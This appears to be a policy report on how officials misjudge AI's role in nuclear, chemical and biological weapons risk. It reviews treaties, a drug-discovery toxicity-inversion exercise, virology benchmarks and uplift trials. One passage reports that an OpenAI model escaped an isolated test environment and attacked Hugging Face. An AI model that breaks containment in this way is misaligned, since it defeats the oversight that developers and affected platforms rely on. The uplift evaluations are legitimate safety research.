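# The gap between perceived and actual risks of AI in policy on weapons of mass destruction

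## What is the knowledge gap, and who says it exists?

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop them from spreading through treaties, inspections, export controls and diplomacy. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the people who do this work have also had to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) helps states or terrorists build such weapons, and whether it helps inspectors and analysts catch those who try. Some specialists think many people in the field judge these questions badly.

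Natasha Bajema, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in California, described the knowledge gap in *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, a December 2024 primer for policymakers and diplomats. She identified "a significant disconnect between AI's perceived risks and benefits", along with uncertainty about the nature of the technology and its limits (Bajema, 2024). She argues that this "knowledge gap" obscures the specific risks and opportunities that matter for WMD and prevents practical solutions. Although the quoted phrase contrasts perceived risks with benefits, her overall argument is about the difference between what officials believe about AI and what it can do.

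Perceived risk can be lower or higher than actual risk, and Bajema describes the field making both errors within a few years. Until recently, she writes, many in the field thought a digital technology would have little effect on the physical work of building a weapon, especially a nuclear one. After ChatGPT, opinion largely reversed, and she thinks it now focuses too much on the dangers of general-purpose models.

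She repeated the claim in September 2025 in *Revolution or Evolution*, written with Mara Zarka of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), which CNS and the Austrian foreign ministry set up in 2010. Bajema and Zarka (2025) acknowledge that technology leaders' warnings about public AI tools may sometimes be overstated. But they still see a critical gap, because diplomats and policymakers "do not know enough" about how AI might open new routes to these weapons. They add that hype and confusion make it hard even for technical experts to tell real capabilities from speculation.

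The evidence for this gap is limited. The 2025 paper came out of a year-long study, with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that combined a literature review, interviews, a survey and a workshop. But the survey asked weapons specialists how AI might affect the making of weapons, and did not ask diplomats what they believe. The 2024 primer presents the gap as an observation, without figures. Both centres also train diplomats, which gives them some stake in saying the gap exists. Bajema has worked directly with this audience (the VCDNP's *Generative AI in Diplomacy and WMD Non-Proliferation* describes a workshop she led for 21 diplomats and policymakers in 2024). Her testimony deserves weight, but it is not a systematic measure of what diplomats believe.

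Other specialists describe their own understanding as unfinished, so an official who is unsure how AI has changed the risks may still be well briefed. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, lists research priorities drawn up after five workshops with experts in AI safety and in deterrence. In April 2026 CNS brought together more than 100 participants from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries and elsewhere. The conference programme still listed as an open question how AI had changed the technical barriers to nuclear and biological weapons (CNS, 2026).

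A February 2026 essay in TIME, co-written by Hersman, argues that AI has already lowered the barriers to engineering a pandemic and that policymakers "have taken note", citing the US AI Action Plan and Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review. The shortfall it describes is in security. On this reading, officials broadly understand the danger but are slow to act on it, whereas Bajema and Zarka think many do not yet properly understand it. They disagree partly about how far the barriers have fallen, which measurement can in principle settle.

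### The treaties and the people who run them

Each of the three kinds of weapon has its own treaty, and the treaties differ a great deal in how much anyone can check.

The main agreement on nuclear weapons is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty commit to pursuing disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspections and accounting are called IAEA safeguards, and are unrelated to the safeguards that AI developers build into their models. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300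 facilities and other locations.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 189 parties and no inspectorate. No international organisation exists to implement it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025). The unit is part of the UN disarmament office in Geneva, and in 2022 the parties agreed to enlarge it from three people to four. Parties are supposed to exchange yearly reports on subjects including laboratories, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. A record 113 did so for 2024, leaving about 75 that did not. Negotiators have been discussing stronger arrangements, including verification, since 2023 and have one session left, in December 2026. Richard Guthrie, who follows the meetings for CBW Events, reports in *The final day of the penultimate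 session and some reflections* (2026) that most of the text had been agreed by August, but he also records an Italian ambassador's warning that the whole process "risks imploding" without a deal.

Chemical weapons are the best-policed of the three, at least on paper. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. By August 2025, member states had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared, and OPCW inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the convention. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of any other, but none has done so.

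These treaties bind states. To deal with terrorists and traffickers, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. It forbids every state to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires every state to pass and enforce laws against such actors. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) supports the committee that monitors the resolution's implementation, and the committee's mandate runs to November 2032, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

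The people who work on policy for weapons of mass destruction have varied backgrounds. A diplomat at a mission in Vienna, Geneva or The Hague is often a generalist on a posting of a few years, with several other subjects to cover. Officials in foreign, defence and trade ministries write diplomats' instructions and decide on export licences. Legislators' staff prepare bills and hearings, usually across many subjects. Technical advisers may know reactor physics or toxicology thoroughly but know little about machine learning. AI already appears in the texts that diplomats negotiate. The United Nations reported that the first draft of the outcome document at the 2026 NPT review conference referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but the fourth revision did not. The conference closed without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so.

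### From research to delivery

A claim that AI "helps build weapons" means little until one knows which part of the work it helps with. Bajema and Zarka divide a weapons programme into five stages:

- Research and development: the creative work of expanding the relevant knowledge, and applying it towards production.
- Acquisition: obtaining source materials, specialised equipment and infrastructure.
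- Production: scaling up, for instance from pilot quantities to mass production.
- Weaponisation: turning the material into a usable weapon, with whatever design, assembly and testing that takes.
- Delivery: getting the weapon to its target.

A proliferator, meaning a state or group that seeks such weapons, has to master all five stages. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 50 per cent chance of success at each stage, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all five is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. If AI made success at the research stage certain, the chance would rise to one in 16. One commentator could correctly report that AI had removed an entire barrier, another that the group would still fail fifteen times out of sixteen, and a third that the danger had doubled. All three would be describing the same change, but an official who heard only one of them would get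 a one-sided view.

It also matters whom AI helps. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" for AI's potential to give novices skills and knowledge they could not otherwise get. A broader definition, more practical for experiments, is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. "Raising the ceiling" means letting already skilled or well-funded actors, such as a state laboratory, do what they could not do before. A trial with novices can measure uplift but cannot show whether AI raises the ceiling. The experts in the 2025 study thought that capable states stood to gain the most.

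Much of the argument depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. It includes dexterity, a feel for when something is going wrong, and the ability to improvise when it does. Bajema and Zarka consider AI's inability to replace this knowledge one of the central limits on its use in a weapons programme, though they expect that robotics and stronger models could weaken the barrier. In December 2024, Bajema had also written that generative AI could not yet transfer the tacit knowledge needed to develop weapons, but that this might change. These are empirical claims about the AI of 2024 and 2025, so they need retesting as models improve.

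### Three questions inside one phrase

The term "knowledge gap" covers three separate problems that writers on the subject often conflate: an official may not know how AI works, may overestimate or underestimate the risk, or may be focusing on the wrong risk.

Ignorance of how AI works is the easiest to describe. Bajema separates predictive AI, which developers train on selected data for one defined task such as spotting anomalies in trade records, from generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or designs. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are generative. The difference matters for threat assessment because a rich state can build a custom system on its own classified data, while a small group will mostly depend on public chatbots and commercial products. Bajema and Zarka therefore want officials to stop discussing "the impact of AI" and instead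 name the tool, the data behind it and the purpose. This ignorance also affects officials when they use AI themselves. An interviewee in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) warned that AI's authoritative tone may lead arms-control diplomats to think their information is more complete and accurate than it is.

Understanding how AI works is different from accurately estimating its risks. A software engineer can know exactly how an LLM generates text without knowing whether it makes a novice more competent in a laboratory. A diplomat who can't explain a neural network may still have a sound estimate of the risk from a good briefing.

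The claim that policymakers attend to the wrong risk is the most open to dispute. Bajema and Zarka argue that the recent literature concentrates on AI and biological weapons, and on what proliferators could do, while neglecting what they intend to do. They think this draws attention away from chemical and nuclear weapons, although several nuclear-armed states are already testing or using AI in early warning and targeting. But how much attention a danger deserves depends on how bad the outcome would be and how well existing institutions cover it, as well as on its likelihood. The BWC Implementation Support Unit describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal compared with other WMD, and the convention it serves has no inspectors. A ministry that puts most of its effort into biological risks could defend the choice on those grounds. Bajema and Zarka accept that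 the biological risk is important and ask for balance. Their request is reasonable, but it would be hard to turn into a budget.

The three failings need different remedies. A course can teach officials how AI works. Correcting an estimate requires someone to take measurements first, and redirecting attention means changing agendas and spending.

### What "actual risk" can mean

Nobody knows the actual risk of AI in weapons of mass destruction the way insurers know the risk of house fires, where thousands of cases a year give a stable rate. But anyone who says that the perceived risk differs from the actual risk assumes that somebody knows it.

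One obstacle to estimating the actual risk is that attacks are rare. Even thirty years without a particular kind of attack is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly chance of almost one in ten. Past frequencies are also a poor guide when the technology is changing. Bajema and Zarka found few historical cases and no robust datasets on the use of AI in weapons programmes, so they relied on expert judgement.

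Secrecy is another, and Syria shows how serious it is. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the complete destruction of its declared stockpile. Yet despite more than a decade of intense scrutiny, the OPCW was never able to verify that the declaration was accurate and complete, and it documented numerous uses of chemical weapons after Syria had joined. Since the Assad government fell in December 2024, OPCW teams have been visiting sites and taking samples to find out what the old authorities hid.

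Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of the same difficulty nearly everywhere. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. Another 61 states had accepted equally extensive inspection rights, but the agency could draw that conclusion only about their declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. These unfinished evaluations show how long it takes to rule out undeclared material even with legal access, though they don't imply that the states are hiding any. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026) reports that the agency has lacked access to some key facilities in Iran since the war of June 2025. If inspectors cannot fully establish what material a state holds, outsiders are unlikely to learn whether its weapons scientists use AI, or to what effect.

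In practice, "actual risk" means the best current measurements of the risk, together with their uncertainty. These include controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI, tests of the models themselves, and the record of known incidents. Where measurements are missing, the assessment has to rely on expert judgement, which carries less weight. Most of the measurements concern capability and provide little evidence about intent, and each applies to the models that researchers had at the time. Because the measurements usually give a range, two officials can hold quite different views within it without either being wrong. A belief counts as part of the gap only if it falls outside that range.

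## What do policymakers misunderstand about AI?

Bajema points out that AI research and weapons programmes have developed side by side since the 1950s. Weapons scientists have long used software that once counted as AI, but people stopped calling it that when it became routine. Those who thought, before ChatGPT, that AI had little to do with building weapons had overlooked this history.

According to Bajema and Zarka, a digital tool can affect physical work in two main ways. It can process parts of the work that people have turned into data, as biotechnology companies do with genomes, or it can act through machines that software already controls, such as 3D printers. AI's effect therefore varies by weapon and by stage of the work. For example, no software can produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, which is the hardest part of a nuclear programme.

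After ChatGPT's release, attention moved to what a chatbot might tell a terrorist, and the US Senate heard conflicting advice on this. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified that AI tools could fill in some of the specialist knowledge behind biological weapons, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) left out those four words when it quoted the sentence, although it added that Amodei thought AI could not yet help build such a weapon. In September Jeff Alstott of RAND told another panel that existing AI could already help non-state actors conceive, design and carry out biological attacks, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). The same document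 records Senator Mitt Romney's remark that 76-year-olds like him would never work out how to regulate AI because "we can barely use our smartphone".

The swing may have been less complete than Bajema suggests. Maggie Hassan, who chaired the September hearing, complained that Congress had paid less attention to AI-assisted terrorism than to other risks to public safety. Weapons specialists may have changed their minds faster than legislators.

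### Treating AI as one thing

Predictive and generative AI are both forms of machine learning. Developers give a program examples instead of writing out rules, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs are accurate enough.

To build a predictive system, developers collect data on one well-defined question, often with the right answer attached to each example. A system for customs officers might learn from past records which combinations of goods, routes and buyers are unusual, then score each new shipment. The same system can't interpret a satellite photograph. If smugglers change their habits, the developers may have to retrain it on new data. Bajema stresses that data quality usually matters more than the algorithm, and in weapons work good data are scarce and mostly secret.

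Developers build a large language model by training it to predict the next words in an enormous amount of text, largely from the internet. The model composes its answers piece by piece, with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. This process does not guarantee that the answers are true, and sometimes it produces plausible falsehoods, which specialists call hallucinations. Users can reduce these errors by connecting the model to trusted documents, which it searches before answering. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on specialised examples, but this costs more and requires curated data and programming skill.

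| | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data it needs | Curated data on one problem | Vast general data, plus specialised data for custom versions |
| What it produces | A score, category or forecast | New text, images, code or designs |
| Typical failure | Poor results when the data do not match the problem | Plausible but false answers |
| Who can build a custom system | Advanced states and large firms | Advanced states and large firms |
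| What smaller groups can get | Commercial off-the-shelf products | Public chatbots and open models |

State laboratories and small groups with a chatbot subscription have such different access to AI that a ministry studying only one will learn little about the other. The biotechnology specialist Alexander Titus made a similar distinction in a statement to US senators. He wrote that language models give many people easier access to knowledge, whereas biological design tools are specific algorithms for engineering things such as proteins.

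The distinction is useful but getting harder to apply. Bajema and Zarka point to AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system for predicting protein structures, which combines both approaches. Specialised tools are also no longer limited to rich institutions. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, notes that a wide range of users can now get relevant chemistry tools commercially or as open-source software. Officials still need to ask which tool a claim refers to, but they should not assume that only a state could have it.

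### Assuming that AI suits every problem

Bajema and Zarka complain that the media often present AI as a magic wand. They propose that before investing in AI, any weapons programme would have to ask what problem it would solve and whether existing methods already solve that problem. If they do, the programme must decide whether an improvement would justify the data, computing power and specialists needed, as well as the new risks.

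Scientists settled many of the technical problems of weapons development decades ago. A state with proven designs might gain some efficiency from AI but has little reason to replace them. Better technical advice does not address the main difficulty for a group that cannot obtain the necessary material. AI has more to offer a programme that lacks important knowledge but has the data and staff to use it. The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed added that analysts tend to expect too much novelty from attackers, most of whom stay with methods they know.

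The test works best for custom systems, which are expensive. It is weaker for public chatbots, because a group can try one without an investment plan and each question costs almost nothing. Some interviewees answered that anyone who needs AI for basic technical questions probably cannot act on the replies. That may often be true, but it is a prediction about how people perform, and researchers have since begun to test it in controlled trials.

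The test also assumes that the people running a weapons programme judge AI sensibly. But they read the same headlines as everyone else, and some may waste effort on a tool that doesn't help them.

### Confusing capability with intent

Bajema and Zarka object to the neglect of intent, because someone who could build a weapon is a threat only if they want to build one. They note that the information needed to do biological harm has become easier to find over three decades, yet few non-state actors have moved from interest to action. Such actors can also choose conventional weapons, which are usually easier to get, use and control.

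This is a good argument against treating every new capability as a sign of imminent attack, but it is less reassuring about groups that already intend to attack. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reminded senators at the September 2023 hearing of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried several times in the 1990s to make and use biological weapons. It failed, but it completed many of the steps with only a handful of trained scientists. Lack of skill was one of the things that held the cult back, so extra skill could make a large difference to a group like it.

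The rarity of malicious intent is a weaker safeguard when more people have the skill to carry out an attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 people in the world have the skill for some attack, that one person in a million wants to carry it out, and that skill and desire are unrelated. The expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI raises the number of people with the skill to ten million, the expected number with both rises to ten, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

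Intent is harder for governments to observe than capability and can change faster, so it may be reasonable for a defence planner to give capability more weight. But it is a mistake to report a capability as if it were a forecast of attacks.

### Mistaking a design for a weapon

At a 2026 hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell said that AI "can design viruses, toxins, biological weapons", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Her list combines organisms, substances and finished weapons, which require very different amounts of additional work. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* goes further, claiming that people can use AI to "design, synthesise and deliver" chemical weapons faster than the OPCW can regulate.

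AI helps most with design, because design happens on a computer. But Bajema and Zarka list several ways a good design can still fail. An experiment may contradict the simulation. A laboratory may make a tiny sample but be unable to produce more safely. Staff may understand a process but fail to carry it out under secrecy and time pressure. The finished weapon must also survive storage and delivery.

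Automated laboratories, where software plans experiments and robots carry them out, sometimes for customers elsewhere, could make it easier to turn a design into a product. The OPCW working group expects them to reduce the need for tacit knowledge, although in March 2026 they were still most common in advanced research. Officials should therefore ask whether anyone has made an alarming design, tested it or produced it in quantity.

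### The drug-discovery exercise

In a much-cited case from 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to discuss how others might misuse its technology. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, then took software that proposes new medicines and normally avoids toxicity, and had it look for toxicity instead.

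In under six hours, the software listed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including a notorious nerve agent and several other known chemical weapons. It rated many of the new molecules as more toxic than that nerve agent. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published an account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, and the team briefed the White House science office.

The known weapons on the list are the strongest part of the result. They were not in the training data, so their appearance suggests that the software could find dangerous chemicals and was not producing noise.

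The evidence about the new molecules is much weaker. Their toxicity was only predicted, and the team used the same scoring to guide the search and to judge the results. Such a search tends to turn up molecules that the model wrongly scores as toxic, along with those it scores correctly. The new molecules were also chemically unlike those used to train the toxicity model, and models are usually less reliable on unfamiliar cases. Urbina and Ekins stopped because they felt they might already have crossed an ethical line. They did not check whether anyone could make the molecules, and they made and tested none. *Integrating Computational and Experimental Workflows for Accelerated Organic Materials Discovery*, published the year before, had warned that in a neighbouring field many computer-generated molecules are probably unstable or have no known route to manufacture. The exercise did not cover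 production in quantity, weaponisation or delivery.

The exercise also involved professionals using their own company's software, not novices using a chatbot. They presented the work at the conference in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The software was a hybrid in the sense used above, a generative model guided by predictive models that scored the molecules it proposed. The exercise therefore provides no direct evidence about what a public language model can do for an amateur.

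Other accounts soon dropped these qualifications. Within two weeks, Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) stated that such algorithms could "easily be inverted to develop bioweapons", although the exercise had concerned chemical weapons and had only generated candidate molecules. The Medicine Maker's *Discovery, Danger, and Duality* referred to "over 40,000 lethal molecules", although nobody had tested them. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), published on the website Lawfare, then introduced the model to a policy audience as able to "design thousands of new biochemical weapons in a matter of hours".

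Journalists shared responsibility with a co-author's university, King's College London. Its press release, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), referred to creating weapons in its headline and repeated the team's own description of the exercise as a "computational proof". The OPCW working group was more careful in 2026. It wrote of molecules "predicted to have very high toxicity" and took the exercise as a sign that AI can reduce the expertise needed to find substances of concern.

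Experts disagreed at the time about how much the result mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that ideas that seem possible in theory have repeatedly failed in practice, and that regulation could be premature without better evidence. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that producing so many candidates so fast could still speed up the work. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) mocked the idea that the world needed AI to invent chemical weapons when it already had plenty. This is the value test again, since few attackers need a new poison.

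The exercise suggests that a few experts with ordinary commercial software could produce, overnight, a long list of candidate poisons, some of them certainly real. That matters most for states and other actors with the chemists and equipment to work through such a list. It also matters for a treaty whose schedules name particular chemicals, because a new substance may not be on them. The exercise justified its authors' main request, which was that drug companies think about misuse, but it did not show how much closer AI would bring a terrorist group to a weapon.

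### Treating the limits of 2024 as permanent

People who have learned to distrust exaggerated claims about AI can make the opposite mistake and underestimate it. They keep repeating that chatbots invent facts, can't plan and know nothing about laboratory work, even after the systems have changed. Bajema's primer is a useful check because it carefully described AI's limits at the end of 2024. Two years later, only part of that description still holds.

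Bajema's account of hallucination is still partly right. She expected the problem to persist as long as developers kept the same basic designs, though she noted that newer models were already much more accurate. Leading models in late 2026 still make such errors, but fewer of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, describes their abilities as "jagged", with strong results on some tasks and serious failures on others. A diplomat should still check an AI-written summary of a treaty. But Bajema also listed hallucination among the reasons why malicious users might not trust a chatbot without consulting experts, and that protection weakens as accuracy improves.

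Her account of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, is out of date. In 2024 most models could not browse the internet without extra software, and they lacked the memory for problems with many steps. She correctly predicted that this would soon change. By March 2026 the OPCW working group was describing agents that pursue broad goals over long periods, try several approaches at once and need little guidance. Cantwell's remarks at the 2026 hearing came a week after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

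The primer's point about narrow tools is still partly true. A model built for one task still can't do another, and governments continue to use many such models. But specialised work no longer always needs a specialised model from start to finish. A general-purpose agent can now run specialised programs and pass the results from one to the next, so an assessment that examines each tool separately may miss what they can do together.

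Bajema reported that experts disagreed about whether machines would soon match human abilities across the board, and they still do. FAS identifies three camps, which see AI as mostly hype, as a powerful but normal technology that institutions will absorb over decades, or as a possible path to systems far more capable than people. Bajema's statement that neural networks were "very far from emulating human cognition" may also still be true, but it has little bearing on risk, because a system can do part of a chemist's job without thinking like a chemist. She also gave creative work and reasoning from context as examples of tasks that resist mathematical treatment, but it is no longer safe to assume that AI is bad at either.

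The primer said that shortages of data and energy, or poor financial returns, might slow AI progress. Those pressures were real, but AI was still improving rapidly in 2026. An official who postponed a decision in 2024 because progress might stall would have lost two years.

The need for tacit knowledge is the most important limit on what AI can contribute to weapons development, and the hardest to judge without hands-on experience. Bajema and Zarka did not present this limit as fixed. They concluded in September 2025 that the effect of the AI systems of that time was evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

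An official can guard against both errors by attaching a date and a named system to every claim about what AI can or cannot do. FAS adds two questions for anyone who proposes a policy: what evidence would change your mind, and do you expect it to arrive before it is too late to act? These questions apply equally to those who want to wait.

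## How much does AI help with biological weapons?

Researchers have measured AI's effect on biological work more often than its effect on chemical or nuclear work, and their results can look contradictory. Language models now answer hard virology questions much better than most virologists. Novices who use these models solve several times as many computer-based biology problems as novices who don't. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI finished the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. None of these studies involved making a weapon, and some come much closer than others to the practical work a weapon would require.

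### Tests of the models alone

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. One of the best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in April 2025. It covers practical problems in virology experiments, which people usually learn to solve at work. Each question lists several statements, and an answer earns a mark only if it identifies all the true ones. Guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about one time in 32. Expert virologists scored 22.1 per cent, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and the option to look things up. OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models, scored 43.8 per cent. Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 beat 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

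Later models have widened AI's lead over the experts. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety test report published with the model. Small differences between recent models mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, one model's score fell from 59 to 55 per cent and another's rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order. Changes of that size could not explain the gap between 58 per cent and the experts' 22.

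Anthropic also sets its models longer design tasks in virology. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two of them, just above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. The company plans to drop another of its automated tests because it doubts that a design with a good score would work biologically. A high score on other benchmarks doesn't show that a user could do the work, either. Righetti points out that when models scored below experts, developers could use the results to help rule out danger. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so developers can no longer use them that way.

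### People working at a computer

The best-known early studies with human participants, published in 2024, were reassuring. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND compared plans for hypothetical attacks by teams with and without a language model. They found no statistically significant difference in quality, meaning that any difference could be due to chance. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

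These findings were sensible for the models of 2023, but RAND's participants used public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the result partly reflected the refusals. OpenAI tested a version with fewer restrictions, and the experts in its study seemed to gain more than the students, which is a reason to study experts as well as novices.

By 2025, Anthropic's trials of written planning had found that its newer models gave novices a notable advantage, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They also ran a broader comparison, using eight sets of biology problems solvable *in silico*, or on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between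 working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical training and could program, worked on longer coding problems, usually one each. Those with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it. This figure is easy to misread because it is an odds ratio, which compares each group's chance of success divided by its chance of failure. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, leaves little doubt that AI helped. Average accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so novices with AI still failed more than four times out of five.

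On the VCT, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. But the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2 per cent alone, and novices using them scored 25.3 per cent. Many novices evidently either failed to get the models' best answers or didn't trust those answers.

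AI did not improve scores on one long virology task, where the group with AI scored 53.4 per cent and the group without it 58.2. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given participants the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's value to a novice may lie in finding and explaining the right source. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

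The novices were overconfident. When they felt completely certain, those with AI averaged about 45 per cent accuracy and those without it about 35 per cent. Someone who acts on a wrong answer in a laboratory may lose days before discovering the mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may be lowering the barriers of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results support the claim about expertise but are much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the study handled any material. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results would carry over to a physical laboratory.

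### People working in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, studied that question in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its randomized controlled trial (RCT), a study in which chance decides who gets what is being tested. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had up to 156 hours over eight weeks for five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers used low-risk materials. They set goals but supplied no methods, so participants had to choose their own procedures and ingredients.

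Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). One more success would have brought the AI group to 6.5 per cent. Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's at 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

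Results for the individual tasks mostly lean in AI's favour:

| Task | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The benefit of AI was clearest in growing cells. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62 per cent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. Across the whole trial, people with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

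Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and a person who gets far into a task adds to the group's total at every step. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated AI's effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so a new trial needs to confirm it.

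The trial was too small to reliably detect the effect it was designed to find. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19 per cent of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it, and outside experts had also expected a larger effect. Completion rates were so low that a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial therefore does not rule out an effect on completing the core tasks, although it found none.

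The few people who completed everything may not have been typical novices. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2 or 3 per cent of each group would have managed both. The figures were 5 and 7 per cent, which suggests that the same able people succeeded at both tasks, though nine people are too few to be sure. Someone planning an attack wouldn't be a randomly chosen Boston undergraduate either. The average novice may therefore be a poor guide to what the most capable and persistent novices can do, with or without AI.

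Participants' accounts help explain the modest benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's confidence in AI fell over the eight weeks. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and ingredients for the assembly task. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the participants with only the internet managed it. People can evidently pick up some tacit knowledge from videos and practice, without a teacher.

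A smaller study at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, had a similar result. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Some used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the others used only the internet. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only ten people it could hardly have been. Even if four people in one group of five had succeeded and only one in the other, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The pilot is more useful for its idea of "real uplift", a gain in what people can do at the bench rather than in what they can describe.

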